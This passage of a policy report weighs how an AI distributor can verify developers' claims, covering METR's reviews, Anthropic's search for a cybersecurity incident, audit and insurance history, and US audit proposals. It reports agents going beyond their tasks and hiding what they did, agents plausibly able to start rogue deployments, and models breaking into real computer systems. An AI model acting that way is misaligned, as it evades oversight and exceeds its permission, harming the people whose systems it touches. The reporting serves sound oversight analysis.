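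The difference matters because Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly crossed that threshold. Anthropic publicly admitted that it had become less confident that it was below the threshold. Still, the Rotterdam firm should ask any reviewer whether the public version conveys the same confidence as the private one, and what the developer took out.

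### Four developers in one assessment

METR's Frontier Risk Report, from a one-month pilot in early 2026, covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information, through a questionnaire and other material, about what the models could do, how quickly they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

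METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under three questions:

- **Means:** what harmful actions could the agents carry out?
- **Motive:** might they try?
- **Opportunity:** would the company's safeguards let them succeed?

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them robust against serious efforts to find and stop them. It expected that to change substantially within months.

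Part of the evidence came from incidents, which METR lists in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and has kept updating since the report. In 25 cases, an agent knowingly went beyond its task and acted to avoid detection or conceal what it did. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent on the list effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all of these incidents if the companies had applied it.

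That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the list can include only incidents that someone found out about. An agent that had erased its traces would probably not be on it. The condition that companies actually apply their monitoring also can't be taken for granted, as the gap in Anthropic's biological filters showed.

The companies could leave the pilot without an announcement until they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR also tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies. The report would therefore be of little help to a distributor choosing between two of the four developers.

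### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic identified the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found in it a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

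All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

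After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is much better evidence than the earlier search, but it could still have missed a transcript that showed none of the signs or that Claude misjudged. In its March review, METR had recommended using several different AI models for important checks, so that the result wouldn't depend on one model's blind spots.

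The fourth incident also weakens one of the arguments for trusting Opus 4.6. In March, METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the released model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident doesn't contradict this, because it involved an earlier version, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew in March that this version had broken into a real system. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents if it wanted to cite not having seen any as evidence.

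Anthropic's own staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, apparently because they had to gather the records for someone else. Preparing for an outside review can evidently help a developer find gaps in its own records before the reviewer has read anything. This is a single case, though, and we have only Anthropic's account of it. Anthropic might also have found the transcripts without METR, but they turned up after it had already announced the results of its first search.

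The Rotterdam firm could get some of the same benefit by asking for records instead of a summary. If the developer says it has had no serious incidents, the firm should ask how many transcripts the developer searched, how it chose them, what it left out, and who or what read them. The firm may not have the staff to read the records itself, but its evaluator could examine a sample, and the developer would still have to compile the collection.

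### How independent the reviewer is

METR did all this work with the developers' permission, and they had some power over what it published.

| Review | Developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | No changes |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less |
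| Frontier Risk Report | No approval of the public report, but control over non-public information and the option to leave silently | Companies had some details removed, and METR noted this only where it judged them highly relevant |
| August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor edits after Anthropic's feedback |
| Research speed, August to October 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

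The power to redact affected the published reviews much more than the veto did, although a vetoed review wouldn't appear in the table. The October review of misalignment was based on a single document and needed no redactions. The assessment of research speed was based on eleven weeks of internal access, and most of its best evidence had to stay secret. An intermediary shouldn't assume that a review with few redactions was thorough.

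METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships with developers influenced the Frontier Risk Report, including the silent exit option and METR's decisions about which redactions to contest. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't judge those omissions for themselves.

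In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to developers' employees, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to models and let it use them for free.

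Gyges is right that METR can't compel anyone to do anything, but his conclusion seems too strong as a judgement of the reviews themselves. Since he wrote in September, METR has called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment far from adequate, while Anthropic still had a veto. It has also told the public that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence on research speed. An intermediary can reasonably trust METR to report serious problems it has seen, but has less reason to assume that METR saw everything or would keep its access if a review threatened a major product launch.

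The terms have since improved somewhat. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team access similar to that of employees. It said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. However, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

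In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks this would let outside scientists judge the evaluators too, and make it harder for developers to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. She also thinks that developers' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so evaluators would do more good by producing new evidence. The Rotterdam firm can ask for more specific claims. "We monitor our internal agents" is hard to disprove, but a reviewer could check the developer's figures for the share of agent activity it monitored last month, how many alerts staff investigated, and how long they took.

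## Whether liability makes a checker more thorough

METR would ordinarily owe nothing to people harmed by a model if its assessment of the model's risk were wrong, whereas an insurer that misjudged the same risk would have to pay claims. If that makes insurers more careful, the Rotterdam firm could learn a lot by finding out which insurers have covered the developer's model and on what terms. But checkers with money at stake have a mixed record, and some checkers have become far more honest without being liable for any losses.

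### Three views of who should check

Weil thinks insurers assess risk accurately because they have to pay claims and would lose clients if they charged too much. This incentive lasts as long as the policy does, so an insurer would keep monitoring a developer after signing. It would reassess the risk if the developer started a major training run or released a model's weights.

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American company that tests products for safety. Fire insurers backed its predecessor in 1894, when electricity was new and they were paying for the buildings that burned down. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but Weil thinks the tests are still rigorous because people who buy an appliance don't want it to hurt them. A business that buys an AI model has less reason to care whether the model could attack a stranger's network. Weil therefore wants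 the law to require developers to carry liability insurance, so that someone with money at stake has a reason to care about that risk.

Supporters of licensed verifiers are instead concerned that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and can't rewrite rules fast enough. Gillian Hadfield proposes a "regulatory market", in which the government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private organisations to check for them, and requires developers to pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball compares his version to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Verifiers could compete to find better methods and could examine risks that no insurer would cover. The government could withdraw the licence of any verifier that was too lenient.

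Weil compares developers who choose their own verifiers to the sellers of mortgage securities who picked lenient credit-rating agencies before 2008. He also argues that a government with enough expertise to police the verifiers would have little need for them. That seems too strong, since a government can repeat a few of a verifier's tests with far fewer experts than it would need to run all of them.

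Other scholars doubt that insurers do much to reduce risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who study insurance law, argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that an insurer often has easier options, such as raising the price, excluding the risk or capping what it pays. If it spends money to find out which precautions work, its competitors can copy the findings for free. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar, extend these doubts to AI. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers struggled to improve their clients' security even though they stood to gain from it.

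### When a thorough check pays for itself

Whether an insurer gains from a thorough check depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a defect that would cause a $50 million loss. A quick review of the developer's documents would find the defect 20% of the time, and an audit that costs another $1 million would find it 80% of the time. An insurer that finds the defect avoids the loss by refusing cover or making the developer fix the model.

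After a quick review, the expected loss is 10% × 80% × $50 million, or $4 million. After the audit it is 10% × 20% × $50 million, or $1 million. The audit therefore avoids a further $3 million in expected losses, three times what it costs. But the insurer saves that much only if it has to cover the whole loss:

| Most the insurer would pay | Expected payout after a quick review | Expected payout after the audit | Saving from the audit | Worth $1 million to the insurer? |
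|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million | Yes |
| $25 million | $2 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | No |

With a policy limit of $5 million, the insurer would spend $1 million on the audit to save $300,000 in expected claims. It does better to read the documents, charge $600,000 for the policy and sometimes pay a claim. The defect remains just as likely, and the client or the victims bear the other $45 million of any loss. In this example, the audit pays for itself only if the insurer has at least $16.7 million at stake.

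Today's specialist AI policies, with limits of $25 million to $50 million, would pass that test, but many other intermediaries wouldn't. Although the law doesn't cap what the Rotterdam firm may owe to injured people, the firm can't lose more than €5 million if that is all it has in assets, so its incentive to check is about as weak as that of the insurer with the $5 million limit.

An insurer may also underestimate the risk. If it thinks the chance of a defect is 1% when it is really 10%, it will expect the audit to save only $300,000, even if it would have to pay the full $50 million.

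Insurers with small stakes can share the cost of an audit. Suppose ten insurers each cover a different client for $5 million, all the clients use the same model, and one defect would cost each insurer the full amount. An audit would cost each insurer $100,000 and save the ten of them $3 million together. Without an agreement to share the cost, each may wait for another to pay. American car insurers similarly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety together, which rates how well cars prevent crashes.

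### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make checkers honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed how these auditors worked.

According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the experiment covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

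- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants reduced their pollution in response, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

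None of these auditors had to pay for the damage that pollution caused. Weil writes that bearing risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification, and the experiment casts doubt on whether it is necessary. The rechecks could expose an auditor's false report and, in the second year, make the auditor lose a bonus. That stake was much smaller than liability for the harm, but it was enough to produce good verification.

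The first three changes took effect together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The effect of the bonus is also hard to isolate, because it came a year later, when the auditors had had a year to get used to the rechecks. The results may transfer better to some AI tests than to others. A second evaluator can rerun 420 bookkeeping tasks, just as a second inspector can measure the same chimney again. An evaluator's judgement that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to recheck, because nobody has an independent measurement to compare it with.

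### When the checker finds the fault and the client goes ahead

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bought home loans in bulk, packaged them into securities and sold these to investors. Many of the banks hired Clayton Holdings to check a sample of the loans first. Between early 2006 and mid-2007 Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans. HuffPost, reporting on testimony to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gives these results:

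| Result of Clayton's review | Share of loans |
|---|---|
| Met the standards | 54% |
| Met them because of a mitigating factor, such as a huge down payment | 18% |
| Failed | 28% |

HousingWire describes the other 46% as "bad loans", but that figure includes the 18% that passed with mitigating factors. Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010) puts the number of loans that failed at 255,802 and reports that the banks waived about 39% of them through, or roughly 100,000.

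Clayton found many faults, and the banks accepted a large share of them. Clayton's clients chose the samples and decided what to do about bad loans. Vicki Beal, a Clayton executive, told the commission that clients used the findings to negotiate better prices from the sellers, among other things (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*). A bank could therefore profit from a careful check by paying less for the loans and then pass much of the risk on to investors.

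Most bad loans never reached Clayton, which typically sampled about 10% of a pool and as little as 5% at the height of the boom. If 28% of the loans in a pool of 10,000 would fail Clayton's review and the bank sends it a random 10%, the sample contains 280 failing loans, of which the bank waives through 109 and removes 171. The 9,000 loans that nobody reviews contain about 2,520 more that would have failed. The review therefore removes 171 of 2,800 failing loans, or about 6%. The share would be higher if the bank deliberately sampled its riskiest loans.

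A client could also order another sample. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, testified that he had heard of a "three strikes" practice, in which sellers and issuers had Clayton sample another 5% to 10% of the pool after it flagged bad loans (HuffPost quotes the exchange). If a rejected loan went back into the pool, it had at least a 90% chance of being left out of the next sample.

A distributor could easily repeat the banks' behaviour. Suppose the Rotterdam firm's evaluator finds that the model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. The firm could use the finding to negotiate a lower price from the developer, sign anyway and tell its customers that an independent expert had examined the model. To prevent this, the firm should write down before the tests which results would make it refuse to sign, and let someone who earns nothing from the sale decide on exceptions.

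### Insurers that carried the loss and still didn't look

Unlike the banks, bond insurers couldn't pass on their losses. They guaranteed investors' interest and principal, first on municipal bonds and later on mortgage securities too, so they had to pay if the loans went bad. They had the incentive that Weil describes, but several of the largest still lost their top credit ratings in 2008, and one, Ambac, filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

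Bond insurers relied heavily on agency ratings of the securities they insured and on the sellers' representations about the loans. According to HousingWire, Johnson testified that the three big rating agencies had rejected Clayton's evidence of poor loans. An insurer that used a rating in place of its own checks was therefore trusting an agency that was paid by the seller and had chosen not to look at that evidence.

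MBIA, one of the largest bond insurers, examined loan files only after the losses began. In its lawsuit against the lender Countrywide, it alleged that about nine in ten of the troubled loans it reviewed didn't meet the lender's own guidelines. It could presumably have found many of these problems by reading a few hundred files before it sold the guarantees.

Part of the explanation is that the insurers didn't expect to pay. House prices had risen for years, so a guarantee on a top-rated security looked almost like free income. Some insurers also had far less capital to lose than they had promised to cover. ACA, a smaller bond insurer, had guaranteed about $69 billion of debt with about $425 million in capital. Both reasons could apply to AI. A model may look safer than it is because it has caused no large loss so far, and the insurer has little reason to pay for an audit until such a loss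 occurs.

### What cyber insurers asked their clients

Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for AI insurance, because cyber insurers also have to assess complex, fast-changing software. For years, they relied mostly on questionnaires that clients filled in themselves. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) at the research organisation RAND examined more than 235 cyber policies that insurers filed with US regulators. The questionnaires focused on the amount and type of data a client held, and covered little about its technical systems. Many insurers used very simple pricing, such as a flat rate or one based on the client's revenue and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for particular security controls.

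An insurer may also try to cancel the policy if it discovers a false answer after an attack, so it has even less reason to check the answer beforehand.

CSIS writes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never built the means of verification that would have let insurers "discipline risk rather than merely price it". It also writes that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, and that their questionnaires became the standard checklist of the 2010s. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both could be partly true if clients adopted the controls on the checklist and insurers rarely found out how well those controls worked.

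Cyber insurers became stricter after they started losing money. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, they raised prices sharply, and many refused to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This supports Weil's view that insurers respond to claims. But they responded only after large losses, and a developer might release several new models before an AI insurer had paid enough claims to learn from.

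Insurers also learned less from each attack than they could have. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers who manage breach investigations often discourage written reports, in case a court orders the company to hand them over. An AI insurer could avoid this by requiring clients to share the technical findings after an incident.

### Certificates that nobody tested

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across the EU. TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It didn't test the implants or examine PIP's business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands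 of women had received PIP's implants.

PIP chose and paid its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and had time to hide the industrial silicone before each visit. Checking invoices for the gel or testing a few finished implants could have exposed the fraud. But in 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. Courts in France and Germany spent years disagreeing over whether TÜV Rheinland had to compensate the victims.

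The case therefore can't show how a certifier behaves when it knows it will have to pay, but it shows that a checker can follow every required step and still miss a crude fraud, because the manufacturer decides what the checker sees. The EU has since required unannounced audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years. The Rotterdam firm's monthly test prompts, sent through an ordinary customer account, would serve the same purpose.

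Many employers have published no audit under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, though the city has enforced it since July 2023. The law requires an employer using such a tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, but the law sets no pass mark. The employer also decides whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply.

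Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits by 391 employers, and they found only 18 audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, but outsiders can't easily tell. The city reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The state comptroller's auditors later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

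### Which arrangement made the difference

These cases differ in many other ways, so they allow some rough comparisons but can't isolate causes as cleanly as an experiment could.

| Checker | Had to pay for the harm? | Who chose and paid the checker? | Did anyone recheck the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | No | The plant | Rarely |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | No | Random assignment; central fund | Yes, at random |
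| Clayton | No | The bank | No |
| Bond insurers | Yes | They checked for themselves | Not before the losses |
| TÜV Rheinland | Disputed for years | The manufacturer | No |
| Cyber insurers | Yes, up to the policy limit | They checked for themselves | Usually only after a claim |
| New York hiring auditors | No | Usually the employer or the tool's maker | Rarely |

Liability seems to make a checker more thorough when the checker would pay a large share of the loss and expects losses to occur. The bond insurers would have paid a large share but did not expect losses. Cyber insurers tightened their standards after ransomware made losses common.

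**The company under examination paid the checker** in several of the failures. Companies also pay UL to test their products today, and Weil still considers those tests rigorous, so this arrangement doesn't always corrupt a checker. It is most dangerous when the people a bad product would harm aren't the ones buying it. Clayton's history also shows that a checker can report honestly to its client and still protect nobody else.

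Random assignment of checkers stops a company from choosing a lenient one. The only evidence for it cited here comes from Gujarat, which introduced it alongside other changes. It would also be hard to use for AI, since few organisations can evaluate a leading model and some of those have conflicts of interest.

**Rechecking** is probably the easiest of the four to copy. Suppose an evaluator could save €20,000 by skipping some of the work, and there is a one-in-five chance that somebody else will repeat the skipped work. The evaluator will do the work if getting caught would cost it more than €100,000 in lost fees and future business.

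The Rotterdam firm can use most of this without waiting for a new law. It can choose its own evaluator, pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and have a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the tests. It can also ask its insurer to share the cost. If the insurer refuses, the firm should check the policy limit before concluding that the insurer considers the model safe.

### The White House accord

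On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). One of its four commitments is to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether a company's safety controls work. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

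In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an external auditor; announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

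The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards, and audits have no required finish date. If the Rotterdam firm's developer announces in January that it has an external auditor, the firm will learn nothing about the model from this. The firm should ask for the contract's scope, the fee arrangement and the date of the first report.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if the government required accreditation. In another commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor asks for rules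 that would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such rules would protect the public too, but an established audit firm has an interest in keeping cheaper competitors out.

People who don't sell audits make the same basic criticism. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditors' complaint therefore seems fair, even if their preferred solution deserves more suspicion.

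### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further by requiring the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless Congress passes it first.

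Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification. The bill contains several of the features that seem to matter in other industries. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer version first. The government could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, which resembles the rechecks in Gujarat.

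But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. For a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, the bill forbids payment that depends on the results and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to later regulations.

The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all liability for the catastrophic risks they assess. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier knowingly approved a model that then caused $2 billion in property damage in a cyberattack but hurt nobody, the property owners and their insurers couldn't recover anything from the verifier under US law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori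 Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, doesn't mention this immunity.

Verifiers could still lose their licences. The government would have to revoke a licence if it found that models the verifier had approved didn't achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. In the earlier example, a checker needed at least $16.7 million at stake to justify the audit. A verifier that expected $40 million in future profits, and a 50% chance of losing its licence after missing a defect, would have $20 million at stake. If it put that chance at only 10%, its stake would fall to $4 million, too little to justify the audit.

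One possible justification for the immunity is that a small evaluator might refuse to examine a dangerous model if one mistake could bankrupt it. Congress could address that concern by capping a verifier's liability instead of removing almost all of it, or by requiring verifiers to carry insurance. Weil thinks an amendment could link the bill to compulsory insurance for developers, which would give an insurer a financial stake in the assessment even if the verifier kept its immunity.

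### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a smaller scheme, in which the state's consumer protection department will approve up to five verification organisations for a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure that level. This lets the state compare several methods, but a verifier that wants customers has a reason to propose a standard that developers can easily meet.

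A developer that passes can use the verification as evidence if someone sues it over personal injury or property damage, as long as the harm falls within what the verifier checked. The verification can't help the developer in a case brought by the state. The developer also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction, so it has a reason to tell the verifier the truth.

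The law doesn't specify who pays the verifiers or whether a victim can sue one. It also doesn't require anyone to repeat a verifier's tests. However, verifiers must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change and must share data with the department. The department may withdraw approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and that harm reflects a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

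A Connecticut verification could eventually be useful to the Rotterdam firm if it covers the version sold in Europe and a risk the firm is worried about. The firm should ask for the verifier's definition of acceptable risk along with the result. The state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. It could make that evaluation much more informative by having a second organisation retest a random sample of the verified models.

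## Setting terms for what cannot be checked

After its checks, the Rotterdam firm has to turn the findings into contracts with the developer, with its own customers and, if it can get cover, an insurer. If the firm has confirmed a claim itself, it can repeat the claim to customers and accept liability if the claim is wrong. If it has only the developer's representation, it can ask for a warranty, a contractual promise that the claim is true, with a remedy if it is false. If nobody knows whether the claim is true, the firm can charge for the risk, cap what it will pay, or exclude the loss.

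A schedule with one claim for each of the four properties might look like this:

| Property | Developer's claim | What the firm found | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | The model solves 80% of the bookkeeping tasks | It solved 331 of 420 in a rerun, above the 322 at which the firm would have disputed the claim | **Covered.** The firm repeats the figure to customers, for this checkpoint and these settings, and compensates them if it was wrong |
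| Training data | The developer collected no pirated books | Searches found none, but only in the data the developer supplied | **Warranty.** If the claim is false, the developer pays the firm's losses and legal costs, without a cap |
| Safeguards | The misuse filter examines every request from the firm's customers | The totals for one month matched, but both came from the developer | **Warranty.** The developer supplies new totals every month; if they don't match, the firm can suspend sales and claim its losses |
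| Dangerous capabilities | The model can't break into a well-defended company network | All 16 attempts failed, which rules out only success rates above about 17% | **Unknown.** The firm sets its price as if the model can, and excludes such attacks from its indemnity |

The exclusion in the last row binds only the firm's customers. EU law doesn't let the firm limit what it owes to injured individuals, so people whose private data was destroyed in an attack might still have a claim. To avoid that risk, the firm would have to decline some sales, for example to customers who want to run the model unsupervised with access to other companies' networks.

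### How deal insurers treat statements that nobody investigated

People who buy companies face a similar problem. The seller makes dozens of statements about the business, such as that its accounts are accurate, and the buyer can't check them all. Many buyers therefore take out representation and warranty insurance, known in Europe as warranty and indemnity insurance, which pays if a statement turns out to be false.

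Griffith (2019), in *Deal Insurance*, surveyed nearly 100 people in the American market and analysed more than 400 merger agreements. A typical policy covered losses up to a limit of 10–20% of the company's price, cost 2–3% of that limit, and left the buyer to bear losses up to 1% of the price. For a company sold for $100 million, a policy with a $10 million limit would cost $200,000 to $300,000, and the buyer would bear the first $1 million of losses.

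Representation and warranty insurance is meant for problems that a proper investigation failed to find, so the insurer expects the buyer to investigate first. In *A Primer on Representation and Warranty Insurance* (Corporate Counsel Business Journal, 2021), James Grayer, a lawyer and former underwriter of these policies, gives the example of a company that assembles staplers. If the buyer discovers that the company has no system for tracking overtime, the insurer will probably exclude claims for unpaid overtime. The buyer should also expect an exclusion if it never checks which employees are entitled to overtime.

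Insurers also rewrite statements that no ordinary investigation could confirm. Clifford Chance's *Representation and warranty insurance deal dynamics* (2025) describes how a statement can stay in the sale contract while the insurer changes or deletes it for the purposes of the policy. For example, if a seller states that customers will pay their outstanding invoices, the insurer will often treat the statement as deleted because it doesn't want to guarantee a future event.

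On the same principle, an insurer would probably refuse to cover the statement "this model will not help anyone commit a crime". It might cover "on 3 November the filter blocked 4,970 of 5,000 test requests", which an evaluator could confirm from the test records. The Rotterdam firm should try to get both statements from the developer, even though only the second is likely to be insured.

Sellers' statements are fairly often false, or at least disputed. Aon, a broker that arranges these policies, reports in *2026 Global Transaction Solutions Claims Study Highlights* (2026) that buyers had notified insurers of at least one claim on about 18% of the North American policies sold from 2019 to 2023. The underwriters Griffith surveyed had reported similar rates, but most of their claims were too small for the insurer to pay anything. Payments have since become substantial. Among North American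 claims that led to a payment, the median was more than $8.2 million in 2025, up from $5.5 million the year before (Aon, 2026).

Investigation doesn't prevent all of these losses. Aon's *Claim Frequency and Breach Trends* notes that buyers usually look closely at a company's relationships with its main customers. Even so, insurers have paid large claims because the seller didn't disclose that a major customer had signalled before the sale that it would leave.

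A twelve-month warranty from the developer could expire before the Rotterdam firm discovers that it was false. About 51% of the North American claims arrived more than a year after the sale, often after the seller had recovered the money set aside for them. For Europe, Clyde & Co's *W&I Insurance in Germany* (2026) cites a report in which about half of claims came after the first year and 22% after the second.

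AI insurers can't copy this system in full, because there is no accepted standard for how thoroughly a buyer should investigate a model. Until there is, the firm should get its insurer to agree in writing which tests are sufficient. Otherwise, the insurer could argue after a loss that the firm didn't investigate the area properly.

Griffith's more basic objection is that if an insurer covers losses from false statements, the seller has less reason to make sure the statements are true and the buyer has less reason to check them. The Rotterdam firm could limit this problem by keeping the developer liable for the first part of any loss, even when an insurer covers the rest.

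### When a false answer cancels the policy

An insurer that discovers a false statement in an application may be able to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed. National laws differ on when insurers may do this.

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, lost a cyber policy in this way in 2022. Its chief executive had signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication for administrative access. Travelers issued the policy in April, with a limit of $1 million according to Reed Smith (2022), and ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May.

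Travelers investigated the claim and sued in July. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on its server. Travelers had some reason to be careful, since ICS had told it during the application about an earlier attack in which hackers used an administrator's password.

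In August the two sides agreed to have the policy rescinded from the start, so no court decided whether ICS's answer was false. Their filing, quoted by Insurance Journal (2022), states that "no insurance coverage shall be available to any person or entity" under the policy. If the attack had exposed the personal data of ICS's employees, the employees could still have sued ICS, but there would have been no insurer to pay them.

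The Rotterdam firm could lose its own policy over a statement that came from the developer. If an application form asks whether the filter examines all traffic, the firm should write that the developer has stated this and describe what the firm itself checked, rather than simply tick "yes". It could also ask the insurer to agree not to rescind the policy over an innocent mistake.

Rescission protects the insurer and a warranty protects the firm, but neither compensates an injured outsider. Suppose the model's medical advice injures several patients, who win €12 million from the firm. The firm has €5 million in assets and a €10 million insurance policy, which together would cover the award. If the insurer rescinds the policy, the firm can pay only about 42 cents of each euro it owes. The firm may have a good warranty claim against the developer, but the patients aren't parties to that contract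 and may wait years for the firm to collect. They could sue the developer themselves, though it is outside the EU.

A warranty is also worth only what the developer can pay. If the developer trained on pirated books, it breaches its warranty to every distributor at once. Twenty distributors that each lost €30 million would claim €600 million in total, and if the developer had €200 million left, each would get about €10 million. Weil points out that the largest harms AI might cause far exceed what AI companies would fetch in liquidation.

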